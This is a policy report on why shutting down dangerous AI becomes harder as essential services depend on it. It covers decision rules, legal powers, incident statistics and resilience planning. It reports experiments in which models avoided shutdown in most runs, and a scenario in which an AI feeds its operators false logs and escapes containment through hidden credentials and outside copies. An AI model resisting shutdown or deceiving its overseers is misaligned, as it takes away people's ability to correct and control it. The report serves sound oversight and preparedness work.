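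Even when a good alarm goes off, officials may be far from certain that a system is dangerous. Suppose one in every 100 systems under investigation is dangerous, and the alarm goes off for 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. Among 10,000 systems, it would go off for 90 dangerous ones and 495 safe ones, so a system that sets it off has about a 15% chance of being dangerous. That is enough to justify a shutdown that does 10 units of damage, but not one that does 40. If a second, independent alarm with the same accuracy also went off, the chance would rise to about 77%.

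An official who shut down every system that had a 15% chance of posing a real threat would be wrong about 85% of the time. Each order could be reasonable, but after several false alarms, operators might comply more slowly and politicians might replace the official.

The rule also assumes that the decision-maker counts the costs to everyone. A government might bear the whole cost of 40 while half of the loss it would prevent would fall on other countries. If it counts only its own half, it will wait until it is 40% sure, instead of 20%. A government that counts the whole loss but passes half of the shutdown's cost to other countries will act at 10%. The American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, cut off users abroad who had no say in it.

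People may also resist a shutdown for reasons other than harm to the public. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* lists economic, political and psychological dependence alongside critical services' reliance on AI. A company may not want to lose revenue, investors may lobby against restrictions, and managers who have staked their reputations on a system may be slow to admit it has a problem.

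These difficulties tend to occur together. Perez compares technologies from escalators to AI agents and finds that dangers become harder to recognise along this range, while stopping becomes more dangerous. Someone who sees a sleeve caught in an escalator can be almost certain of the danger, and pressing the stop button does very little harm. With an AI agent that serves many organisations, q is harder to estimate and C is higher.

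### Matching the response to the danger

The closest published match to this decision rule is Gruetzemacher's proposal that the threshold for using a measure should be roughly proportional to the damage the measure would do. Gruetzemacher's framework sorts incidents into three classes by how much disruption to infrastructure they justify. It also separates AI systems that deliberately undermine human control from accidents, such as many systems interacting too fast for people to follow.

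| Class | Disruption it justifies | Response to a hostile AI | Response to an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most about one data centre | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches and human checkpoints |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Network shutdowns and denial of computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators |
| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutdown of power and production | Shutdowns coordinated across several countries |

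Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents. They act automatically and reset quickly, like the trading halts stock exchanges use after a sharp fall. Against a hostile AI, officials would deliberately escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. Circuit breakers are mostly unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care for very many people.

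The framework would ideally set, for each incident, the level of damage that justifies stronger measures. But a shutdown can only prevent future damage, so what an AI has already done matters mainly as evidence of what it will do next. If closing the halls would cause 40 units of harm, authorities that waited for the AI to cause 40 units first might lose most of the benefit of acting.

Gruetzemacher also distinguishes cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible", using a definition from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. In the decision rule, C is very high in the first case and r is close to zero in the second. Interdependence mainly raises C, but Gruetzemacher notes that people who depend on AI for long enough may lose the skills they need to survive without it, or become unable to agree to switch it off.

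Preparation can help in both situations. For example, large power systems could keep physical shutdown controls that no hacker can bypass, which would keep r above zero. Governments could reduce C by protecting supplies of food, medicine and electricity against the effects of a shutdown. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they know the harm will be manageable. This might also deter a hostile AI by making the threat of a shutdown more credible.

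Reducing C from 40 to 10 lowers the required certainty from 20% to 5%, which supports this argument. Whether real officials would respond this way is an open question. Researchers could test it with exercises like the one in Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), *Infinite Potential*, in which a simulated US National Security Council committee had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They could run the same scenario once with good backup services and once with poor ones, then compare the recommendations.

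Gruetzemacher says this kind of preparation is politically easier than slowing AI development, but also that no state has acted on existing research into feeding people after a catastrophe. Preparation may therefore go unfunded even if it is less controversial. The framework also leaves out detection and verification, so it is of little help to officials estimating q.

### Measures of last resort

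The rule's results are bleakest when an AI has already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that the United States could in theory take alone and at short notice: damaging electronics with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue system.

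Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. Electromagnetic pulses would do enormous damage to critical infrastructure and could start a nuclear war, yet might not disable the AI. An internet shutdown would severely disrupt essential services and would probably be incomplete. AI tools would be more precise, but they are speculative and might themselves escape control.

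These measures combine a high C with a low r. A measure with a 30% chance of preventing a loss of 200 is worth at most 60, even if the danger is certain. The loss from a rogue AI that threatened humanity would be far greater than 200, so an extreme measure could still pass the test.

Vermeer adds to the simple rule the condition that the measure must weaken the AI more than it weakens people's ability to keep fighting it. If a failed attempt destroys communications and power, the next attempt will be harder, so the full harm includes a lower chance of success later.

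The study deliberately excludes local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, so its pessimistic conclusions do not apply to an AI running in a few known buildings. It recommends planning with other countries before a crisis so that coordinated local responses are possible, and it puts the most emphasis on preventing one.

### Can dependence alone end human control?

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers. If AI fills these roles, people lose influence even if they can still vote. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they depend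 less on taxing them.

Competition increases dependence on AI, because a company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a country that limits AI may fall behind its rivals. People may also stop learning a skill because they expect AI to replace it, so a service can lose its human fallback before the AI is good enough to do the job. Changes in one part of society then weaken the others, as when companies that profit from AI use their wealth to influence the government that regulates them.

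The decision rule shows how this could end effective control over shutdown. Suppose L stays at 200, a shutdown would always work, and the damage it causes starts at 10 and doubles every five years. The certainty officials need before ordering one rises from 5% to 20% after ten years and 80% after twenty. After 25 years, the damage is 320, which is more than L, so no evidence could justify the order. Officials would still have the legal power to shut the system down, and the AI would never have resisted.

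This result depends on L staying the same. An AI that does more of society's work can usually do more damage if it is dangerous, and if L doubles as often as C, the required certainty stays at 5%. Dependence is a greater obstacle to a shutdown when the danger has little to do with the essential service. For example, a model might schedule pumps safely for hundreds of towns while criminals use it to attack banks. Each new town would increase the damage from a shutdown without making the attacks any worse.

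Kulveit and colleagues also expect people to evade restrictions more as the restrictions become more expensive. If so, a rising C would reduce r too, because operators would have more reason to keep a banned system running. They still consider intervention possible, though they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In the past, people have organised against new technologies, changed their minds about them and fought over their use. A society that saw itself becoming dependent on AI might therefore resist long before a shutdown became too damaging to order. New York's inquiry into its utilities' use of AI is a small example of such a response.

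The objection weakens the claim that disempowerment will happen gradually and without much opposition, but it does not refute the mechanism. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, and argue that economic pressure could undermine the political and cultural means of resistance. Jedlička lists lock-in among the social forces that will shape AI's future, and expects that conflict could be very disruptive. Neither paper measures how quickly the potential damage from removing AI is increasing.

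### Reasons to expect that shutdown will remain possible

Many arguments that AI threatens humanity's survival assume that people could not easily switch off a dangerous system. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the main arguments for this assumption need much more support.

One argument is that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep itself running. Thorstad replies that an AI may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that a catastrophe would frustrate many of them. The argument therefore needs further assumptions about which goals the AI has and how it weighs them.

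The experimental evidence is also limited. Thorstad examines a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. No run involved serious harm, so the study is weak evidence, in either direction, about how an AI would behave in a catastrophe. O3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 also all date from 2025.

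Thorstad also examines two mathematical arguments. Elliott Thornley proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that expects better results from staying on will try to stop people from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad answers that a shutdown request gives the agent new evidence that continuing could do harm. An agent that cares about people's wishes may then prefer to stop, just as Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it has found but drops it when told to.

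The other proof, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, assumes that an AI is equally likely to learn any set of goals that fits its training. In a new situation, most of those goals would give it a reason to avoid being shut down. Thorstad considers the assumption of equal likelihood implausible because AI systems apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases. For example, a model that has learned not to steal ordinary snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

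Misjudging the risk also has a downside, which Thorstad calls a safety tax. One research team trained simple agents to be indifferent to how long they ran, so they would have no reason to resist shutdown. In a game where pressing a button gave an agent more time to collect coins, they pressed it only about half the time and collected fewer coins.

If Thorstad is right, r may be higher than many researchers fear, but C stays the same. He also does not claim to have proved that dangerous systems would obey.

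*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* finds that AI systems are relatively easy to shut down, technically, while they remain in data centres. It rates data centre inspections and chip shipment tracking as ready to use, but chips that report their own location still lack working prototypes. It also warns that hardware will become harder to track if governments delay.

This finding supports a high value of r for today's largest systems, which need a lot of specialised hardware. It does not help estimate C, because a shutdown can be technically simple and still stop ambulances. The paper also recommends fail-safes for power grids, supply chains and stock markets, so that problems with AI do not spread through them.

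Replacing one model with another reduces C more directly. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), a study of business software, argues that companies that write their own programs with AI can change AI suppliers fairly easily, because several suppliers offer similar models and the company keeps the code. Companies that buy finished software may become more locked in as vendors build AI into it. A small water utility probably buys its control software, so it may find switching harder than the study's main finding suggests.

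A replacement may also share the original's fault. Suppose switching reduces the damage from a shutdown from 40 to 10, but there is a 50% chance that the new model is just as dangerous. The shutdown then prevents only half of the expected loss, so officials need 10% certainty to justify it, compared with 5% if the replacement is safe and 20% if there is no replacement.

AI depends on chips, electricity and buildings that people control. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models mathematically how long such dependence can protect the weaker side. In this model, control over computing gives people leverage, but the leverage fades as the AI stops needing them. Institutions can protect people for longer by making the AI lose something in a conflict, as long as that loss stays large compared with what the AI can produce.

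For now, AI cannot build its own power stations or chip factories, so this leverage is considerable. If the AI is a passive tool, as in Ostley, the leverage applies to the company that runs it. But a threat to withhold electricity is credible only if the people making it can bear the consequences. Ostley's utility could credibly threaten to switch off a substation that served only the AI, but the substation also feeds the hospital, so the company has good reason to doubt that the utility would do it.

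## Who has the legal power to shut down AI that essential services rely on?

Ostley's electricity utility may have no legal right to switch off the substation. American utilities generally have to serve any customer who pays and follows the connection rules. They can disconnect a customer for reasons such as unpaid bills or a danger to the grid, but not because of what its computers are doing. A public official would have to order the disconnection, and Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the government decided tomorrow that an AI had escaped control, no federal or state official could lawfully cut its power in time.

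### Six responses, mostly in private hands

Private companies would carry out most of the steps in Colgan and colleagues' escalating series of responses.

| Response | Who can carry it out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Revoking credentials and voluntarily disconnecting the network | The developer or the cloud provider | The AI holds credentials that nobody knows about |
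| Shutting down the model | The developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
| Closing the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, cannot be reached or is compromised |
| Forcing a network disconnection | Network providers, internet exchanges and the building's operator | They miss one connection, or the legal powers prove unsuitable |
| Disconnecting the electricity grid | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

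The government appears only in the last row. Officials would need to take that step if the developer was unwilling or unable to act, if the AI had compromised the developer's systems, or if people could not agree quickly enough that control had been lost. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable AI could cause all four situations by deceiving or coercing the people in charge.

The main scenario in the analysis involves a moderate danger. A mid-sized company licenses a model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while feeding the company false logs. The original developer has no control over the adapted version. Officials might ignore legal obstacles if civilisation were at stake, but they would probably have to respect them in a case like this. The analysis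 covers only AI systems that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere.

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways in which an order to cut power to an AI could fail, including trouble locating the AI, backup power on site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. The legal uncertainty arises partly because Congress wrote the existing emergency powers for other purposes. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which PJM asked the energy secretary to use in the May 2026 heatwave, covers temporary connections and the generation and delivery of electricity. No one has tested whether the secretary could use it to cut off one customer when the grid had plenty of power. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close some communications facilities in wartime or under threat of war, but no president has used it to disconnect a data centre.

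If the companies involved don't act voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues consider the courts the realistic route to a shutdown. There are precedents from cybercrime. Perez cites court orders from 2010 and 2011 against Waledac and Coreflood, two networks of hijacked computers, but notes that investigators first had to identify the equipment behind them, and that harm can continue while investigators gather evidence and wait for an order.

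A court would also take into account how a shutdown would affect essential services. An American judge deciding on an emergency injunction considers whether it would serve the public interest and whether granting it would do more harm than refusing it. The risk of a hospital losing its mains supply would be a strong argument against the order. The judge would in effect be comparing the danger from the AI with the damage from the shutdown, using evidence that the AI company and its customers would dispute.

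Colgan and colleagues say that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) writes that it is "dangerously unclear" even who would use a kill switch, as well as what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI?

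The 1,213 incidents in Perez's study come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses that held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop rules for classifying incidents, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently apply the rules to the other 1,400. Perez excluded 187 of those in which AI was incidental to the harm.

In 972 of the remaining incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. A company that withdrew its product only after the harm was complete did not count as having stopped it. In the other 241, the stop came from:

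- a private organisation's own decision in 76 incidents
- a government agency's order in 58
- a court order in 41
- a platform or cloud provider in 34
- a technical cut-off within the system in 32

Perez also examined what it would have taken to stop the system in the 972 incidents where it was not stopped. In 340 of them, a means of stopping it was available but unused. In the other 632, either nobody had the legal or institutional authority to require a stop, or the technology for one did not exist.

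| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

The fourth row may be a poor guide to essential services, even though a failure of power, water or ambulances would do physical harm, because vehicles, robots and chatbots account for 42 of its 51 cases of missing technology. A self-driving car needs to recognise a hazard within a second or two. A data centre already has breakers that somebody can open, so the obstacle to shutting down AI there may more often be a lack of authority to do so.

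The overall share of 80% depends heavily on one of Perez's rules. It classifies harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a lack of legal authority, because the main gap is the absence of a duty to remove the content. Reversing the rule only in cases where the two models disagreed and it decided the classification would lower the share to 68% at most extreme. The rule's influence is probably larger than that, since Claude also cited it to explain 331 of the 506 cases of missing authority.

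The two models' classifications of what had stopped the system matched in 80% of incidents, but their classifications of whether a stop was feasible matched in only 60%. Perez also checked 24 incidents where the models matched, mostly difficult or serious ones, and changed the classification of five. The database is also biased, because an event may never become public if an operator stops the system before it does any damage. The share of dangerous systems that nobody stops is therefore probably below 80%.

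### What the laws require

Perez also surveyed forty documents that govern AI, including laws, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Three of those, from the European Union, Korea and Vietnam, apply to a running system, and the other four apply to a service or its use. None of the forty covers the servers, the chips or the power supply.

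The measures below differ in whom they would allow to act and in how they treat the services that a stop would disrupt.

| Measure | Status | Who could stop the AI | Provision for essential services |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Adopted in 2024, with a delay to this article proposed in 2025 | Staff who oversee a high-risk system | The system must halt "in a safe state" |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | In force | The company or user, at the request of a central government agency | The recipient may refuse for "good cause" |
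| Montana's Right to Compute Act | In force since 2025 | Nobody specified | A risk policy for AI that controls critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Developers and some operators of computing clusters | Developers would have had to consider disruption |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Referred to a House subcommittee and not enacted by early October 2026 | AI companies, on the orders of the homeland security secretary | The secretary would consider disruption and backup systems |

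Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to build in a stop button or similar control. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it for these uses until December 2027 at the latest.

Under Article 26(5), an organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed creates a risk. If Ostley were in the EU and its pump scheduler counted as high-risk, the water utility would have to stop using it in that case. The article makes no exception for a utility without a fallback. The AI would keep running for every other customer.

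Under the EU AI Act, no public authority can directly shut down an AI system. National authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a risky system, and may give it up to 15 working days to do so. The European Commission can require the maker of a general-purpose model to withdraw it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers suit a planned decommissioning better than an emergency. The Act also doesn't define a safe state, so a provider's engineers might be satisfied that the scheduler for a town's water supply has stopped cleanly even though the reservoir is slowly emptying.

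Korea's law is closer to an emergency power. Under Article 60, the head of any central government agency can ask a company to shut down an AI if necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. The article does not specify whether a hospital's reliance on the AI would be good cause. Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across all central government agencies, with no dedicated body to use it. A newer Korean AI law, in force since January 2026, adds no power to halt a running system, though it allows funding for research into how an emergency shutdown could work. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, lets the competent agencies require a suspension or recall after a serious incident.

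No American law specific to AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 relied on export controls instead. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed that September, recommends controls and audits but does not mention stopping an AI.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut down a model, its training and any derivatives they controlled. Before a shutdown, they would have had to consider the risk of causing "disruptions to critical infrastructure". The bill did not say how much disruption would justify leaving a dangerous model on. A developer might also not know what a shutdown would disrupt, since a water utility could be using its model through another company's software. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it regulated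 models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

A later California law, SB 53, requires developers to report serious safety incidents but gives nobody the authority to interrupt a model. The CalMatters commentary *California will need more than a ‘kill switch’* (2026) describes the state as only beginning to set guardrails.

A bill in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the homeland security secretary order an AI company to slow, suspend or shut down its system after a serious incident. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The secretary would then have five days to decide, and a federal appeals court could review the order. When writing the detailed rules, the secretary would have to consider whether companies should be able to move dependent operations to a backup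 system or an earlier version of the model. That could help Ostley's water utility if the earlier version was safe.

The bill's orders would go to the company that operates the AI, not to cloud providers, landlords or electricity utilities. If the company refused or had lost control, the secretary would again face the problem that Colgan and colleagues describe. Perez also criticises the bill for applying only after an incident and for setting no time limit or conditions for a restart. A utility therefore could not tell whether to plan for a week without the AI or several years.

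An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, argues that Washington must create safeguards while companies slow down. The Washington Examiner article against the bill claims that a compulsory shutdown switch would itself cause a disaster. This could be at least partly true because, as Perez points out, an impostor could issue the stop command. A false order to shut down a model that hundreds of hospitals use would do the same damage as a real one. Perez proposes authenticating each command and checking that the sender has authority to give it. This would reduce the risk but could slow down a genuine order.

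An early version of Montana's law would have required operators of AI-controlled infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return to human control. The final version requires only a risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard. The Act also protects the right to own and use computing equipment, so the state must narrowly tailor any restriction on lawful use to a compelling public interest. A Montana agency that wanted to close a whole data centre would probably have to explain why it could not shut down only the AI.

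The UK has no general AI statute. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. One objection was that American superintelligent systems would overwhelm Britain anyway. This is a reasonable doubt about whether a national switch would protect against foreign AI, but it does not apply to a dangerous system running in a British data centre.

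British ministers could try to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows them to make regulations in an emergency. The regulations must be proportionate and lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones, so they would suit an emergency shutdown better than decommissioning. The Act's definition of an emergency includes serious disruption to water, energy, communications or health services, so a badly planned shutdown could create a second emergency.

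### Nobody has to be able to work without AI

A legal power to shut down an AI is easier to use if the services that depend on the AI can keep running without it. Perez finds that neither AI laws nor existing rules on continuity of service require hospitals, banks or utilities to be able to keep essential services running without AI. American rules for health data, grid cybersecurity and banking do require emergency and recovery plans, but a utility might meet such a rule with a second copy of the same AI, which wouldn't help if that AI had to be shut down.

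Perez proposes a duty to maintain a minimum level of service, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. Regulators in each sector would set the level, because interruptions do more harm in some sectors than in others. The authority that orders shutdowns would need a similar plan for itself, so that it does not depend on a system it might have to stop.

### Designation as critical infrastructure

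Governments are also considering rules that would help keep AI running. In September 2024 the UK designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, the category that includes energy and water. The government wanted to help operators prepare for and recover from cyberattacks, IT failures and extreme weather. It promised a dedicated team of officials and priority access to the security agencies, and hoped the change would reassure investors.

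Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in August 2026 that the president designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. American law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. The federal cybersecurity agency uses four tests for a new sector:

1. Its parts provide a common function.
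2. Disrupting it would be debilitating.
3. Existing rules don't adequately manage its risks.
4. It would benefit from the coordination that designation brings.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI needs to be designated a critical infrastructure sector because existing rules don't cover attacks such as tampering with training data, and because so few companies build the models that other sectors use. A flaw in one model could spread to everything built on it. The designation would let the government appoint a lead agency, decide which companies belong to the sector and develop security standards.

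American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes a narrower proposal, to designate only AI data centres. It warns that attacks or an unstable grid could disrupt other connected infrastructure, and calls for spare computing capacity to maintain "continuity of compute". Spare capacity is sensible protection against an attacker, but it would also give the AI somewhere else to run during a shutdown.

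Neither the British designation nor the American proposals would make it illegal to close a data centre. But to designate AI under the American test, the government would have to find that losing it would be debilitating. An AI company fighting a shutdown order could cite this finding in court as evidence that the order was against the public interest. The finding would be weak evidence about any one model because it would cover the whole sector, but it might still slow the case down.

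Critical status can also affect who keeps electricity during a shortage. During the winter storm of February 2021, Texas utilities cut power to natural gas facilities that had not registered as critical customers, which left some power stations short of fuel. The state then passed a law to identify the most important gas facilities so that utilities could avoid cutting them off. If AI data centres gained similar protection, utilities and grid operators would have to plan to keep them supplied. That would conflict with newer policies in Texas and at PJM, under which some large data centres must give up grid power before homes do.

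The breadth of a critical infrastructure designation can also affect whether the authorities can shut down an AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation defines the AI sector to include model developers, data centres, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI services, so a hospital's diagnostic system and an image generator would belong to the same sector. If the authorities protected the whole of Ostley's server hall, the AI's machines would gain the same status as the ambulance computers. If they protected only the dispatch service, they could still stop the AI, provided its machines had their own breaker.

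Designation could make a shutdown easier in one respect, by giving the government a map of the AI sector's assets, which it now lacks. Officials could then find out which company ran a dangerous system, where it was and whom to call. The British team of officials might help in the same way with data centres, if its job included helping to close them safely as well as keeping them open.

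## Which deployment choices keep a later shutdown affordable?

The simplest time to make an AI system easy to remove is before anyone depends on it. A separate breaker for the AI's machines is a small addition to the plans for a new server hall. Adding one ten years later may mean switching off the ambulance service's computers while electricians rewire the building.

### Why early choices are hard to undo

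David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can easily change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. Once they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. By the time worse problems became clear, people had built their towns around the car.

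Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people can easily correct if they turn out badly, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve this problem. His advice suits AI because a separate breaker is useful whatever the AI later does wrong.

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), W. Brian Arthur showed how early choices can determine later ones. In his model, buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies. Buyers differ in which one they prefer, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it.

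Suppose water utilities are choosing between a pump scheduler that works with any company's AI model and one built around a single model. Half of them prefer each product. Each utility gives 6 points to the product it prefers, and gives each product 1 point for every earlier buyer, because a popular product has more trained staff and better support. Utilities buy the product they prefer until one product leads by 7 buyers, and after that every utility buys the leader. If the utilities arrive in random order, it takes 49 purchases on average to reach that lead, and either product is equally likely to get there first. The single-model scheduler, which is harder to remove, could therefore win all later purchases by chance.

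Economists dispute how often lock-in to a worse technology happens. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued from 1990 onwards that famous examples, such as the QWERTY keyboard, are poorly supported, and that anyone who would gain from a switch has a reason to pay for it. That incentive may be weaker for AI in critical infrastructure, because much of the harm from a shutdown falls on people who had no part in buying the system.

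### Separating AI from essential services

If the AI has its own sites, breakers and power lines, the authorities can remove them without disrupting essential services. In the example network, moving the county's dispatch computers to another building reduces the damage from 40 to 10 when both server halls are closed.

How much this saves depends on how likely the AI is to be dangerous when officials have to decide. As in the earlier decision rule, suppose a dangerous AI would cause a loss of 200 and shutting it down would certainly prevent that loss.

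| Probability of danger | Best choice before the move | Best choice after the move | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Leave the AI on, expected loss 6 | Leave the AI on, expected loss 6 | 0 |
| 10% | Leave the AI on, expected loss 20 | Shut it down, damage 10 | 10 |
| 30% | Shut it down, damage 40 | Shut it down, damage 10 | 30 |

The move cuts the cost of a shutdown from 40 to 10. If the chance of the loss is 30%, officials would order the shutdown either way, so they save the full 30. If the chance is 10%, they would refuse a shutdown that cost 40 and accept an expected loss of 20. The move lets them shut the system down for 10 instead, which saves them 10. The saving rises steadily from 0 at a 5% chance to 30 at a 20% chance.

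The county has to pay for the move long before it knows whether there will be an alarm. Suppose that, over the building's life, there is a 5% chance of an alarm that puts the probability of danger at 10%, and another 5% chance of one that puts it at 30%. The move is then worth 0.05 × 10 + 0.05 × 30, or 2. On these grounds, the county should pay 1 for it but not 5.

A second dispatch site protects against fires, floods and ordinary breakdowns as well as dependence on AI, so the risk from AI doesn't have to justify the whole cost. This only partly answers the objection that redundancy is too expensive, since a town that duplicated everything would still waste a great deal of money.

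Steffenson argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that operators still tend to put off such spending because connecting systems is cheap and good for profit margins, while the value of resilience is nearly impossible to measure until a crisis. Steffenson, who manages research at Idaho National Laboratory, recommends that engineers identify the functions that cannot be allowed to fail, trace how the operator delivers them, and redesign them so that no digital attack can cause the worst outcomes. This is meant to limit the consequences of an attack without disconnecting everything. Steffenson also argues that this one-off expense becomes easier to justify as the yearly cost of cyber-defence rises. That claim needs testing, because the article gives no figures and the laboratory developed the methods Steffenson recommends.

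### Spare models from other suppliers

A utility that can run its pump scheduler on either of two models can keep its pumps on schedule if one model is ordered shut down. It has to test both models whenever either changes and avoid features that only one supplier offers, which may mean accepting a slightly worse scheduler. The Pentagon's replacement of Claude suggests that installing another model is easier and quicker than replacing workflows built around the old one.

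A spare model helps only if the shutdown order doesn't cover it too. Suppose losing the scheduler would do 20 units of damage, and there is a 30% chance that the spare shares the main model's fault. The spare then reduces the expected damage from 20 units to 6. A second spare with an independent 30% chance of sharing the fault would reduce it to 1.8. If both spares shared the main model's faults for the same reason, such as similar training data, the second would add nothing.

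Evidence on ordinary mistakes suggests that different models are unlikely to fail independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The study did not measure dangerous behaviour, and the correlation for a fault serious enough to justify a shutdown may be higher or lower.

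The utility should therefore prefer one backup that works differently from its language model over several that work the same way. An older program that follows fixed rules may schedule the pumps less efficiently, but it is unlikely to share the language model's faults, and an order to stop using language models would not apply to it.

### Keeping manual operation usable

Two cyberattacks show what happens when an organisation suddenly has to work by hand. Both removed automation without warning, as an emergency shutdown would, though neither involved the loss of an AI.

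On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers at more than 50 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), they also disabled the devices that let control rooms operate the breakers remotely and flooded one company's call centre with calls. The companies sent engineers to the substations to work the breakers by hand and restored power within six hours.

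More than two months after the attack on Ukraine's power grid, staff were still running the substations manually. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) notes that the companies had restored service to customers but were operating under constraints. Engineers had to drive to the substations to do work that operators used to do from the control room, so any new fault would probably have taken longer to fix.

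The Ukrainian companies could recover quickly after losing remote control of their equipment because their breakers still worked by hand and their engineers knew which ones to close. Ostley's water utility would have the opposite problem if its pumps worked but nobody remembered how to schedule them. The Ukrainian case is therefore better evidence for keeping hand controls on equipment than for relying on staff to take over the AI's decisions.

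Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, lost its computer networks to hackers on 19 March 2019. Hydro said four of its five business areas kept production close to normal with labour-intensive manual procedures. The fifth, Extruded Solutions, which makes parts for carmakers and builders, suffered most.

Security Affairs' *Norsk Hydro estimates losses between $35M* reports that Extruded Solutions was running at about half capacity on the Friday after the attack. Most of its units then recovered to 70–80%, but the building systems unit had almost stopped. After 17 days, those same units were at about 90% and building systems was at about 75%, still with many workarounds (Claims Journal, 2019).

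Hydro's office systems took longer to restore. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the company postponed its quarterly results by five weeks while it restored its reporting, billing and invoicing systems. A plan that covers only the factory floor or the pumps can leave an organisation unable to bill its customers.

| Period | Hydro's estimate of the cost, in millions of Norwegian crowns |
|---|---|
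| First full week | 300–350 |
| First quarter of 2019 | Up to 450 |
| Whole of 2019 | 650–750 |
| Later total | About 800 |

Roughly half of Norsk Hydro's cost for the year arose in the first week, which suggests that a fallback is most valuable if staff can start it within hours. BTW Media's *Norsk Hydro manual recovery became part of the control record* adds up the company's accounts and notes that they leave out costs to workers, customers and suppliers. Hydro recorded 712 million crowns in insurance payments over two years, close to 90% of the later cost total, but an insurer might not pay for a shutdown that a government ordered.

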